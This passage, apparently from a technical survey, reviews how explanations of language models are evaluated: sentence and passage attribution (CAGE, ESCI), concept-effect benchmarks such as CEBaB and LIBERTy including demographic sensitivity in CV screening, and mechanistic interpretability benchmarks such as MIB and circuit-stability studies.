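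The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 40 per cent, comes from a different measure, attribution coverage. For this, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems. Coverage is the share of the original sentences that each receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With three original sentences, each needs between 17 and 50 per cent. The table gives the maths results as row attribution / CAGE, where "sentence removal" means removing one sentence at a time:

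| Model | Area, integrated gradients (lower is better) | Area, sentence removal (lower is better) | Coverage, sentence removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.257 / 0.229 | 0.289 / 0.213 | 0.237 / 0.420 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.429 / 0.412 | 0.285 / 0.221 | 0.262 / 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.310 / 0.297 | 0.238 / 0.184 | 0.191 / 0.442 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 / 0.196 | 0.195 / 0.154 | 0.230 / 0.425 |

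CAGE improves sentence removal much more than it improves integrated gradients. The coverage gains are weaker evidence than the faithfulness results because spreading credit evenly can raise coverage. If a problem has at least as many original sentences as irrelevant ones, an explanation that gives every sentence the same score has a perfect coverage of 1. Sending influence along more paths may also make the scores more even, and the comparison has no uniform or random baseline to check this.

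The rescaling also has drawbacks. Every generated sentence passes on a total influence of 1, even a stock phrase that the model would have written after almost any prompt. Removing negative scores hides the difference between supporting a sentence and discouraging it. In one example, a model had to list some of the facts in its prompt, and CAGE attributed some influence on later items to a fact the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz think this shows the model keeping track of used facts to avoid repeating them. But any influence of the first listed item on the later ones would produce the same attribution.

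Even so, the simplifications seem to help in practice. In a sentence-removal test of Qwen 3 8B on a question-answering dataset, the area was 0.186 for full CAGE, 0.214 for CAGE without either constraint, and 0.241 for row attribution.

### When only text is available

All these tests use output probabilities. If an interface returns only text, a researcher has to judge whether newly generated text still contains the original content. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does this for one output sentence at a time. Its method, ESCI, trains a small model on 20,000 prompts and responses to recognise which ones belong together. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a given output sentence. After training, ESCI makes no calls to the explained model, whereas LIME makes 1,000 calls for a typical prompt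 of about 15 sentences.

To test a selection $x_S$, the researchers run the explained model once with only those sentences and once with only the others. A function $F$ measures how well each new text preserves the target sentence $y_T$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\big) \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F\big(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T\big)$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness here both measure what remains, whereas ERASER measured what was lost, so a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. The faithfulness gap is the difference between the two scores.

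$F$ has three versions. *Entailment* uses a separate language model to test whether the new text implies the target sentence. *Similarity* compares the embedding of the target with that of each new sentence and takes the closest match. Entailment is stricter in principle, since "he made his debut in 1993" and "he made his debut in 1994" may have very similar embeddings. The third version, which served as a check on the open models, uses the explained model's probabilities, rescaled between their values for an empty prompt and the full one.

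These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote short biographies from lists of facts:

| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between prompt and output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to score the sentences | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Llama, asked to score the sentences | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
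| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simple word matching comes first on probability but does worse than ESCI on entailment. The choice of $F$ can also favour a method built on a similar measure. Text-only LIME learns from BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, so its lead on similarity may come partly from its training. To avoid this, the researchers did not train it on sentence similarity itself, but BERTScore is still a related measure.

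They report that ESCI's entailment gaps exceed those of the explained models' own explanations, but this is true only for Llama, one of the two open-weight models tested. The other, Gemma-2-9B, had a gap of 0.289 for its own selections, compared with 0.228 for ESCI's. The researchers also applied ESCI to GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, but measured only agreement with other language models' choices.

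The gap has the same weakness that Huang and Chan found in the soft measures. Selecting more sentences leaves more information in the sufficiency test and less in the comprehensiveness test. A random selection of half the facts should have a gap near zero, and larger random selections should have positive gaps. The random baseline selects few sentences, so its large negative gap does not show how well a random selection as large as ESCI's would do.

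### Answers from memory

A model may still produce a fact after it is removed from the prompt. When the researchers removed the sentences ESCI had selected, Llama's entailment score was still 0.512. They attribute such high scores to memory. In one example, the instruction asks for a biography of the baseball player Craig Paquette, so a model that has memorized facts about him could supply some of them without the list in the prompt. Those memorized facts may be inaccurate, though. Even with the list, Llama gave his birth year as 1968 instead of 1969.

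The scoring rule could also produce high values. The entailment model distinguishes three cases (implied, contradicted and neither), but the researchers drop "neither" and rescale the other two to sum to 1. If a new biography doesn't mention the target fact, the entailment model might give 98 per cent to "neither" and 1 per cent to each of the others, and the score would be 0.5 instead of near zero.

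One result for Gemma suggests that this matters. The researchers select every sentence with a positive score. Attention weights are always positive, so attention-based methods should select all the facts, and the comprehensiveness test should then remove them all. Yet the score after removal is 0.859 for these methods, compared with 0.572 for ESCI, which should leave some facts in place. Memory alone cannot easily explain why the score is higher when every fact is removed, but a vague reply that contradicts nothing would explain it.

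Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of memory directly. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models on cybersecurity documents. They asked the original and fine-tuned models 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of fine-tuning. They used four attribution methods to score the passages for each model.

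Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Agreement between two random rankings of six passages would be about 0.3. Scores also fell after fine-tuning for the three methods that use output probabilities. None of the methods could identify which passages the model had already learned. The best was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

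Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. Their example is a documentation page stating that a command works in version 1 of the pandas software library. If the model already knows this, removing the page has no effect on the answer, so the page gets a low score even though a user checking the answer would want to see it.

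A passage's low score on a removal test is correct if the question is what drove this model's output. Fine-tuning changed the model, so a faithful explanation may have to change too. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of the text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries. Removal tests measure only the first, so a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

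## Concept explanations checked against known causal effects in five models

The attribution scores so far belong to words, sentences or passages. An employer who screens CVs with a language model may instead want to know how much gender or work experience changes its decisions. A concept explanation estimates such an effect, for example of a change from four years of experience to nine. To check the estimate, a researcher needs a counterfactual text in which only that concept, and whatever follows from it, is different. (Such altered texts can also test self-explanations.)

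### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to write the second versions. Crowdworkers took 2,299 restaurant reviews and changed what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, leaving the rest alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The difference between the model's outputs for the two versions is the individual causal concept effect:

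$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x,\,c\to c') = f(\tilde{x}^{\,c\to c'}) - f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original text and $\tilde{x}^{\,c\to c'}$ is the version with the concept changed from $c$ to $c'$. Since $f$ gives a probability for every label, the effect is a list with one number per label.

The effect measures how a concept changes the model's prediction, which can differ from how it changes human ratings. When the service went from bad to good, human star ratings rose by 0.98 on average, while the rating predicted by a fine-tuned BERT rose by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT should give the larger figure.

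Abraham and colleagues tested explanation methods on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM. A simple baseline, which compares the model's output on a review with its output on another real review that has the desired concept values, did as well as or better than most of the specialised methods. The performance of INLP, a specialised method that removes a concept from the network's internal representation, depended heavily on the model. Its error in the direction of the effect was 0.59 on BERT and 0.58 on RoBERTa but 1.00 on GPT-2, the same as for random explanations.

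The human reference is uncertain. The dataset has 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. Most pairs differ by no more than one star in their final rating, but one star is about the size of the whole effect of service.

### One CV through a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes and some random noise. They built three datasets this way: personal statements from CVs, interviews with nurses at risk of workplace violence, and patients' posts about their symptoms. These are two of the equations for the CVs:

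$$\text{education} = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(\text{race}+\text{age}+\text{gender}) + \varepsilon_E\big)$$

$$\text{status} = \text{round}\big(0.45\,\text{education} + 0.25\,\text{age} + \varepsilon_S\big)$$

Every concept takes numerical values. For example, gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and socioeconomic status runs from 0 (low) to 2 (high). The program limits each result to the allowed range. Toker and colleagues took inspiration from US labour statistics but do not claim that the equations describe the real world.

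GPT-4o then turns each list of concept values into a text. It also receives a persona, with details such as a career motive, and a template taken from a real personal statement. One resulting CV belongs to a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education, nine years in digital marketing and a low socioeconomic status. To produce her counterfactual, the program follows three steps:

1. It keeps the noise values, persona and template from the original.
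2. It sets her socioeconomic status to medium.
3. It recomputes every concept that depends on status, and GPT-4o writes a new CV from the updated list.

In this case nothing else on the list changes. Medium status makes volunteering more likely, but not by enough to change her volunteering value. A change in education would have affected more of the list. If her $\varepsilon_S$ were 0.1, her status with a high-school education would be 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, which rounds to low. With a bachelor's degree it would be 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.80, which rounds to medium, so the new CV would change both her education and her status.

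GPT-4o writes at temperature zero, which means it always picks the most probable token. The same concepts and noise should therefore always produce the same text, so Toker and colleagues treat the measured effect as exact. But rewriting a whole CV can change more than the concept. In one example, the original CV says the candidate has thrived "despite coming from a low socioeconomic background". The new one says her medium background gave her a strong work ethic, but it also says she has led teams, which the original never mentions. If a model prefers the new CV, the leadership claim may be the reason.

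### Two ways to score an explanation

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "not recommended", 0.40 to "potential hire" and 0.10 to "recommended" for the original CV, and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 for the new CV. The true effect is the change in each probability, (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). Suppose an explanation method estimates this effect as (−0.05, 0, 0.05).

Error distance is the average of three measures from CEBaB. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 0.07. The difference between their lengths, which compares only the size of the effects, is 0.05. The cosine distance, which compares only their direction, is 0.13. The average is 0.09, and a perfect estimate would score 0.

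Order-faithfulness asks only whether the explanation puts two changes in the right order. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, proposed it as a condition that a method either meets or fails. Toker and colleagues turned it into a score. For two changes $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the same text, it is the share of labels $k$ for which

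$$\text{sign}\big(\text{ICaCE}_k(c_1)-\text{ICaCE}_k(c_2)\big) = \text{sign}\big(M_k(c_1)-M_k(c_2)\big)$$

where $M$ is the explanation's estimate. If more education raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and higher status raises it by 0.05, estimates of 0.12 and 0.02 are both far too small but get full marks for that label. Guessing the order should score about 0.5.

Error distance depends on how strongly the model reacts, a weakness Edin and colleagues also found in removal scores. On the nurse interviews, one matching method has a lower error on Llama-3.1 than on Qwen-2.5 (0.37 against 0.65), but its order-faithfulness is also lower on Llama (0.56 against 0.65). Llama's predictions barely change on this dataset, so even a poor estimate will have a small error.

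### The methods and the models

Three of the explained models learned each task from 1,500 generated texts: DeBERTa (an encoder), T5 (an encoder-decoder) and Qwen-2.5 (a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters). Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o received only a prompt. Toker and colleagues compared four families of explanation method:

- *Counterfactual generation* asks another language model, here Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text, and records how the explained model's output changes.
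- *Matching* searches a collection of existing texts for the three most similar ones that already have the new concept value, and compares their average output with the original's.
- *Concept erasure* removes the concept from the network's internal representation and records the change in output. The version used here, LEACE, removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the concept.
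- *Concept attribution* finds a direction in the network's activity for each concept and divides the credit for the model's predictions among the concepts, using Shapley values.

Erasure and attribution need access to the network's internals, so Toker and colleagues ran them only on the three fine-tuned models. Neither performed well. The erasure method, LEACE, which they applied only to symptoms, had an error of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46. The attribution method produces only an overall ranking of concepts, and it ordered 33 to 45 per cent of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset.

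The best method was matching with a fine-tuned encoder, a DeBERTa trained to predict the same label as the explained models. Its average error was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness 0.74. The other matching methods measure similarity with a general-purpose sentence encoder, with a DeBERTa that has had no training on the task, or by comparing predicted concept values. These are the errors for each model, averaged over the three datasets:

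| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Matching, exact concept values | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Matching, untrained DeBERTa | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
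| Gemini's edits | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

### Is GPT-4o harder to explain?

The fine-tuned matcher's error triples from DeBERTa to GPT-4o, while the sentence encoder's rises by only 0.04. Most of the matcher's decline therefore seems to come from losing its advantage over the encoder, since a model that was simply harder to explain should make every method much worse. The matcher's error is 0.33 lower than the encoder's on DeBERTa, 0.05 lower on GPT-4o and almost the same on Llama. Order-faithfulness shows the same pattern, with the matcher scoring 0.88 to the encoder's 0.69 on DeBERTa, but 0.70 to 0.67 on GPT-4o.

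That advantage probably comes from the matcher's resemblance to the explained DeBERTa. They are nearly the same network trained on the same task, so they are likely to treat the same texts as similar. Sharing an architecture is not enough, since the DeBERTa without task training has a higher error on DeBERTa than on T5. T5 and Qwen share the matcher's task but not its design, and their errors fall in between. The fine-tuned matcher comes last of six methods at ranking the eight CV concepts by their overall effect on GPT-4o. It puts 64 per cent of pairs in the right order, while three of the other methods get 79 per cent.

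A stronger test would be to train a separate matcher to imitate each explained model instead of predicting the dataset's labels. If the error on GPT-4o stayed near 0.48, GPT-4o itself would be the more likely cause.

Results on CEBaB also count against the idea that prompted models are harder to explain. Gat and colleagues used this benchmark to test explanations of three fine-tuned encoders and two prompted Llama-2 models. For edits by ChatGPT, averaging the three distances gives an error of 0.34 on DistilBERT, the smallest encoder, and 0.27 on the larger Llama.

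The fine-tuned matcher's success on LIBERTy looks surprising given the same study's results. Gat and colleagues tried a sentence encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings, and its average error was 0.66, the same as for choosing a match at random. This may be because an encoder trained on star ratings places reviews with the same rating close together. When used to find a review like the lobster one but with good service, it may return another four-star review, which makes the estimated effect of service close to zero. Toker and colleagues think their encoder finds better matches because it has learned features specific to the task, but the encoder on CEBaB had also learned such features.

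### Edited texts and regenerated texts

Gat and colleagues had found that texts edited by a language model gave much better explanations than matching. LIBERTy reversed this result. The table compares the average errors of edits made without any worked examples in the prompt and of the best matching method on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | How the reference texts were made | Edits by a language model | Best matching method |
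|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | People edited the originals | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Tweets about political topics | GPT-4 edited the originals | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| LIBERTy | GPT-4o wrote new texts from concept lists | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The explained models differ between benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Toker and colleagues argue that edits did well on CEBaB because people and language models edit short reviews in much the same way, so a method could score well by imitating human editing. Results on the tweets, a second benchmark by Gat and colleagues, suggest that the reference edits don't have to be written by people. GPT-4 made the reference edits there, and ChatGPT's edits still came out well ahead, although two models from one company may also edit alike. In both benchmarks, the reference is an edit of the original text.

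A LIBERTy reference can differ from an edit by Gemini because it includes the knock-on changes that the equations require and any incidental rephrasing by GPT-4o. Gemini edits without the equations, so if it changes a candidate's race from Black to Asian, it has no basis for adding a degree, whereas the equation for education adds 1.2 before rounding. Gemini's edit may then accurately show how race affects the explained model's output with education held fixed, but LIBERTy counts it as an error because its reference is the total effect.

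Knock-on changes cannot explain all of the error, though. In the disease dataset, five of the seven symptoms influence no other concept, so a careful edit should come close to the reference. Yet Gemini's edits do worst there, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Incidental rewriting may partly explain this. In one example, GPT-4o removed a patient's slight weakness but also added that the symptoms made it hard to keep up with a young niece and nephew.

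The scoring rule may have contributed too. On Llama, the order-faithfulness of Gemini's edits to the symptom posts is 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ties are a likely cause. If two edited posts get exactly the same prediction, the explanation gives no order, and the formula counts that as wrong whenever the true effects differ.

Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs and chose one that names the concepts to hold fixed and those that may change in response. They report that it performed best, but in their figures another prompt did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 rather than 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 rather than 0.54. The difference is too small to close the gap with matching.

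Gat and colleagues also proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the approximate texts get the same predictions, on average, as the true counterfactuals. Gemini's edits evidently do not meet that condition on LIBERTy, where their order-faithfulness averages 0.49.

### Sensitivity to race and gender

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model reacts to a concept, whatever explanation method is used. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the label probabilities, which gives a number between 0 and 2, and average it over texts. The last row shows the effect on the label in the causal model itself:

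| Model | CVs: race | CVs: gender | CVs: education | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.30 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| T5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
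| Causal model | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.36 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.23 |

GPT-4o reacts less to race and gender than the fine-tuned models do on the CVs, but on the nurse interviews it has the highest sensitivity to race of all five models. Toker and colleagues conclude that commercial models react much less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to, but GPT-4o is the only commercial model in the study. Llama has low scores for every concept in the nurse interviews, including department, so its low scores for race and gender need no special explanation. Unlike Llama and GPT-4o, the fine-tuned models also learned from data in which race and gender affect the label.

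The scores also include indirect effects. If changing a candidate's race in a CV also changed their education, the output of a model that ignored race completely would still change. In the nurse data, race and gender both influence the department a nurse works in, and GPT-4o reacts strongly to department, which could explain much of its high score for race.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) isolates the demographic signal more cleanly by adding one signal to a CV, either as a line at the top or through the candidate's name, and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. It then compares the change in score with the variation between repeated runs on the same CV. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) addresses models whose own dependencies are unknown. It tries to infer a causal graph for each of three language models from chains of generated counterfactuals,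 then checks whether each graph is stable and predicts the model's outputs.

A model can have low average sensitivity and still treat groups unequally. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 CVs using subtle markers of ethnicity and gender, such as languages and hobbies. The 18 models they tested systematically favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. A small shift in score can decide who is shortlisted if it always goes in the same direction.

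### Test texts written by an explained model

Toker and colleagues defend synthetic text by arguing that an explanation must account for what the model does with a text, whatever its source. This is a good defence of the measured effects, but the ranking of methods may not carry over to real documents. Matching is easier when one generator wrote every candidate text from a short list of concepts. With only 500 texts for training and validation, a DeBERTa model learned to identify the concept values with 90 to 96 per cent accuracy. Real CVs differ in many ways that no short list covers, so a close match may not exist.

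Human annotators rated the texts as fluent and the counterfactuals as plausible. They found 98 to 100 per cent of the listed concept values in the interviews and symptom posts, but only 85 per cent in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content more heavily. If GPT-4o leaves a candidate's race out of a CV, no model can react to race directly, and all the sensitivity scores for race will be too low.

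GPT-4o's results are also harder to interpret because it is scoring its own writing. If it associates medium socioeconomic status with leadership, it may add leadership experience when it writes the CV and then score the CV higher for it. Its measured sensitivity to status would then depend partly on how it writes. The other models read the same added claims but may give them less weight. Toker and colleagues used Gemini for the edits, which separated the editor from the author of the reference texts, but they did not separate the author from the model being explained. Having a second language model write texts from the same concept lists would show how much GPT-4o's scores depend on reading its own prose.

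## Methods that explain internal components, compared across models

To find which parts of a network produce a concept effect, researchers study activations, the numbers each component outputs while the network processes an input. A transformer's main components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that runs through all the layers.

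The usual test of a component is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on a counterfactual sentence and records how the output changes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark around this intervention. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares methods for finding where a model represents a single variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. Both tracks use four tasks:

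- *Names:* after Mary and John go to a store and John gives an apple to someone, the model should write "Mary".
- *Arithmetic:* addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits.
- *Colours:* multiple-choice questions whose answer is stated in the prompt.
- *Science:* multiple-choice school questions, in an easy and a hard set.

Four of the models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The researchers trained the fifth to contain a known circuit for the name task. It makes little sense to explain how a model does a task it cannot do, and GPT-2 gets at most 10 per cent right on any task except the name task. The name task is therefore the only one that covers all four ordinary models.

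### Scoring a circuit at every size

A circuit-finding method scores every connection in the network. Mueller and colleagues keep the top-scoring share $k$ of the connections and patch everything else with counterfactual activations. They then measure $m$, the gap between the logits of the original answer and the counterfactual answer (a logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it to a probability). The circuit's faithfulness is

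$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ is the whole network and $\emptyset$ is the network with everything patched. Suppose the whole model favours "Mary" over "John" by 4, and the fully patched one favours "John" by 4. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that push towards the wrong answer. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so the benchmark has two scores:

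$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave more like the model, with 0 as its best value. The researchers measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and join the points with straight lines.

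This calculation gives even a useless method some credit. If its circuits recover nothing until they include every connection, the line from $f = 0$ at half the connections to $f = 1$ at all of them encloses an area of 0.25. CPR is then 0.25 and CMD 0.75, which is about what random rankings get. Among the best-scoring methods, small gaps in CMD can matter, because the circuits small enough for a person to study account for little of the area. A method that recovers nothing with 2 per cent of the connections and everything with 5 per cent has a CMD of only about 0.03.

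### Which circuit methods work on which models

Exact patching changes one connection at a time. Attribution patching estimates the same effect much faster by multiplying the change in activation by a gradient. Its integrated-gradients versions use the counterfactual as the reference and interpolate either the input embeddings or the activations. Information flow routes use no counterfactual and look for components whose output closely resembles the next component's input. These are the CMD scores, where lower is better:

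| Method | Names: GPT-2 | Names: Qwen | Names: Gemma | Names: Llama | Easy science: Gemma | Easy science: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Same, integrated over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Same, integrated over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
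| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The methods rank in broadly the same order across models. Attribution patching of connections beats attribution patching of neurons everywhere in the table, and the integrated versions are usually at or near the top. But the order among the leading methods varies. Integrating over activations is best on Qwen's name task and by far the worst of the three on Llama's science questions.

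Results on GPT-2, the model researchers have studied most, are a poor guide to results on other models. Exact patching scores best on GPT-2 but among the worst on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes clearly beat random scores on GPT-2 but do worse than random on Gemma and Llama in the same task.

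The model with the known circuit allows a more direct check. The score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Attribution patching integrated over activations scores 0.81 and plain attribution patching scores 0.73, but exact patching scores 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Mueller and colleagues say that neuron-level circuits do poorly on both scores because each neuron brings all its outgoing connections with it. CPR on the colour questions is an exception, with integrated attribution patching of neurons scoring highest of any method on both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87). On Qwen's name task, however, it gets 0.29, about the same as random. CPR has no fixed maximum. The highest score is 3.20 on Gemma's name task and 2.30 on GPT-2's, but this does not mean the methods explain Gemma better, for the same reason that raw removal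 scores cannot rank models.

The test also favours some methods by design. Patching with counterfactual activations found better circuits than patching with average activations, but the benchmark also patches with counterfactual activations to score the circuits.

### Testing an internal variable by changing it

The second track starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. When Llama adds 17 and 25, it may compute a carry variable, which is 1 here because 7 + 5 exceeds 9. Suppose a method locates this variable in certain features of the activations. The researchers run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and copy those features into the run on 17 + 25. If the features do encode the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

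The methods differ in what they treat as a feature. The simplest feature is a neuron, which here means any single number in the activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each SAE feature stands for one idea. For both neurons and SAE features, the benchmark trains a mask that selects which ones to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns directions in the activation space, using the hypothesised variable as its training signal.

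The table shows average scores over the layers tested, with higher values better. The last column swaps the entire vector.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, easy science | Gemma | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| | Llama | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Answer token, easy science | Gemma | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| | Llama | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
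| Continent of a city | Gemma | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| | Llama | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit | Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| | Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The city questions come from RAVEL, an extra dataset for this track. Across all tasks, neurons average 1 to 14 points higher than SAE features in all 16 comparisons on Gemma and Llama. If each method is judged by its best layer, SAE features lead in three of the 16, by one point each. The ranking of DAS, neurons and SAE features therefore varies much less than that of the circuit methods, although only two models had SAEs to test.

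Supervision probably explains part of the result. The mask can combine any number of neurons to suit the variable, but an SAE's features were fixed beforehand by training to reproduce activations using few features at a time. If that training spread the answer's position over many features, or lost part of it, swapping features would work less reliably. The benchmark also doesn't score how easy the selected units are to understand. A mask may pick hundreds of neurons that mean nothing individually, so the result doesn't show that neurons make better explanations for people. DAS's lead suggests that the useful directions often don't line up with single neurons.

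A high score at one layer can also be misleading. In both multiple-choice tasks, swapping the whole vector transfers the answer token perfectly at the best layer for both models, because it transfers everything else in the vector too. Mueller and colleagues say the methods may have scored low on the carried digit because they missed it, or because the models may add numbers without using one.

### What the shared task improved

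The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task opened the benchmark to competing teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports three entries for circuits and one for variables.

One circuit team averaged the scores of four methods. On the name task, this gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for attribution patching integrated over inputs. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data, dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign, and improved how it selected from the rest. CPR on the name task rose from 2.08 to 2.39 on Llama but fell from 3.20 to 3.01 on Gemma.

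Arad and colleagues describe all the entries as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, but some results do not fit that description. On Llama's colour questions, the resampling team's CMD was 0.45, while the three connection-level methods in the table above scored 0.09 to 0.14. The third team traced whole paths through the network and got a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2's name task but 0.57 on Qwen's. Exact patching showed the same pattern.

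The winning method for variables added non-linear functions to DAS during training. On Llama, the score for a city's country rose from 58 to 70, but the score for the carried digit did not improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can learn to compute a variable itself, even if the model never does. The simpler of the team's two versions did about as well as the more flexible one, which eases this concern slightly, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls.

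### How much a circuit varies

The benchmark scores each circuit's behaviour but doesn't test whether repeating the analysis would find the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with attribution patching on GPT-2 Small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, found a circuit for each resample, and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both.

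The average index was 0.56, which means two circuits of 20 connections would share about 14. Circuits from freshly generated data or reworded prompts overlapped more, with averages of 0.79 and 0.80. A resample repeats some texts and omits about a third of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset, which may explain the lower overlap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

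Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching on GPT-2, the effect of a connection typically varied from text to text by about half its average size. Attribution patching added noise, which often made the variation larger than the average effect.

The settings matter even more. For a task in which the instruction-tuned Llama must name a later year than the one in the prompt, one configuration found 28 connections and another found 10, with only three in common (an index of 0.086). The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs, so a good behavioural score does not identify a unique circuit. On the name task, the circuits' instability is less informative because none of them explained the model well: they disagreed with it on 69 to 82 per cent of inputs.

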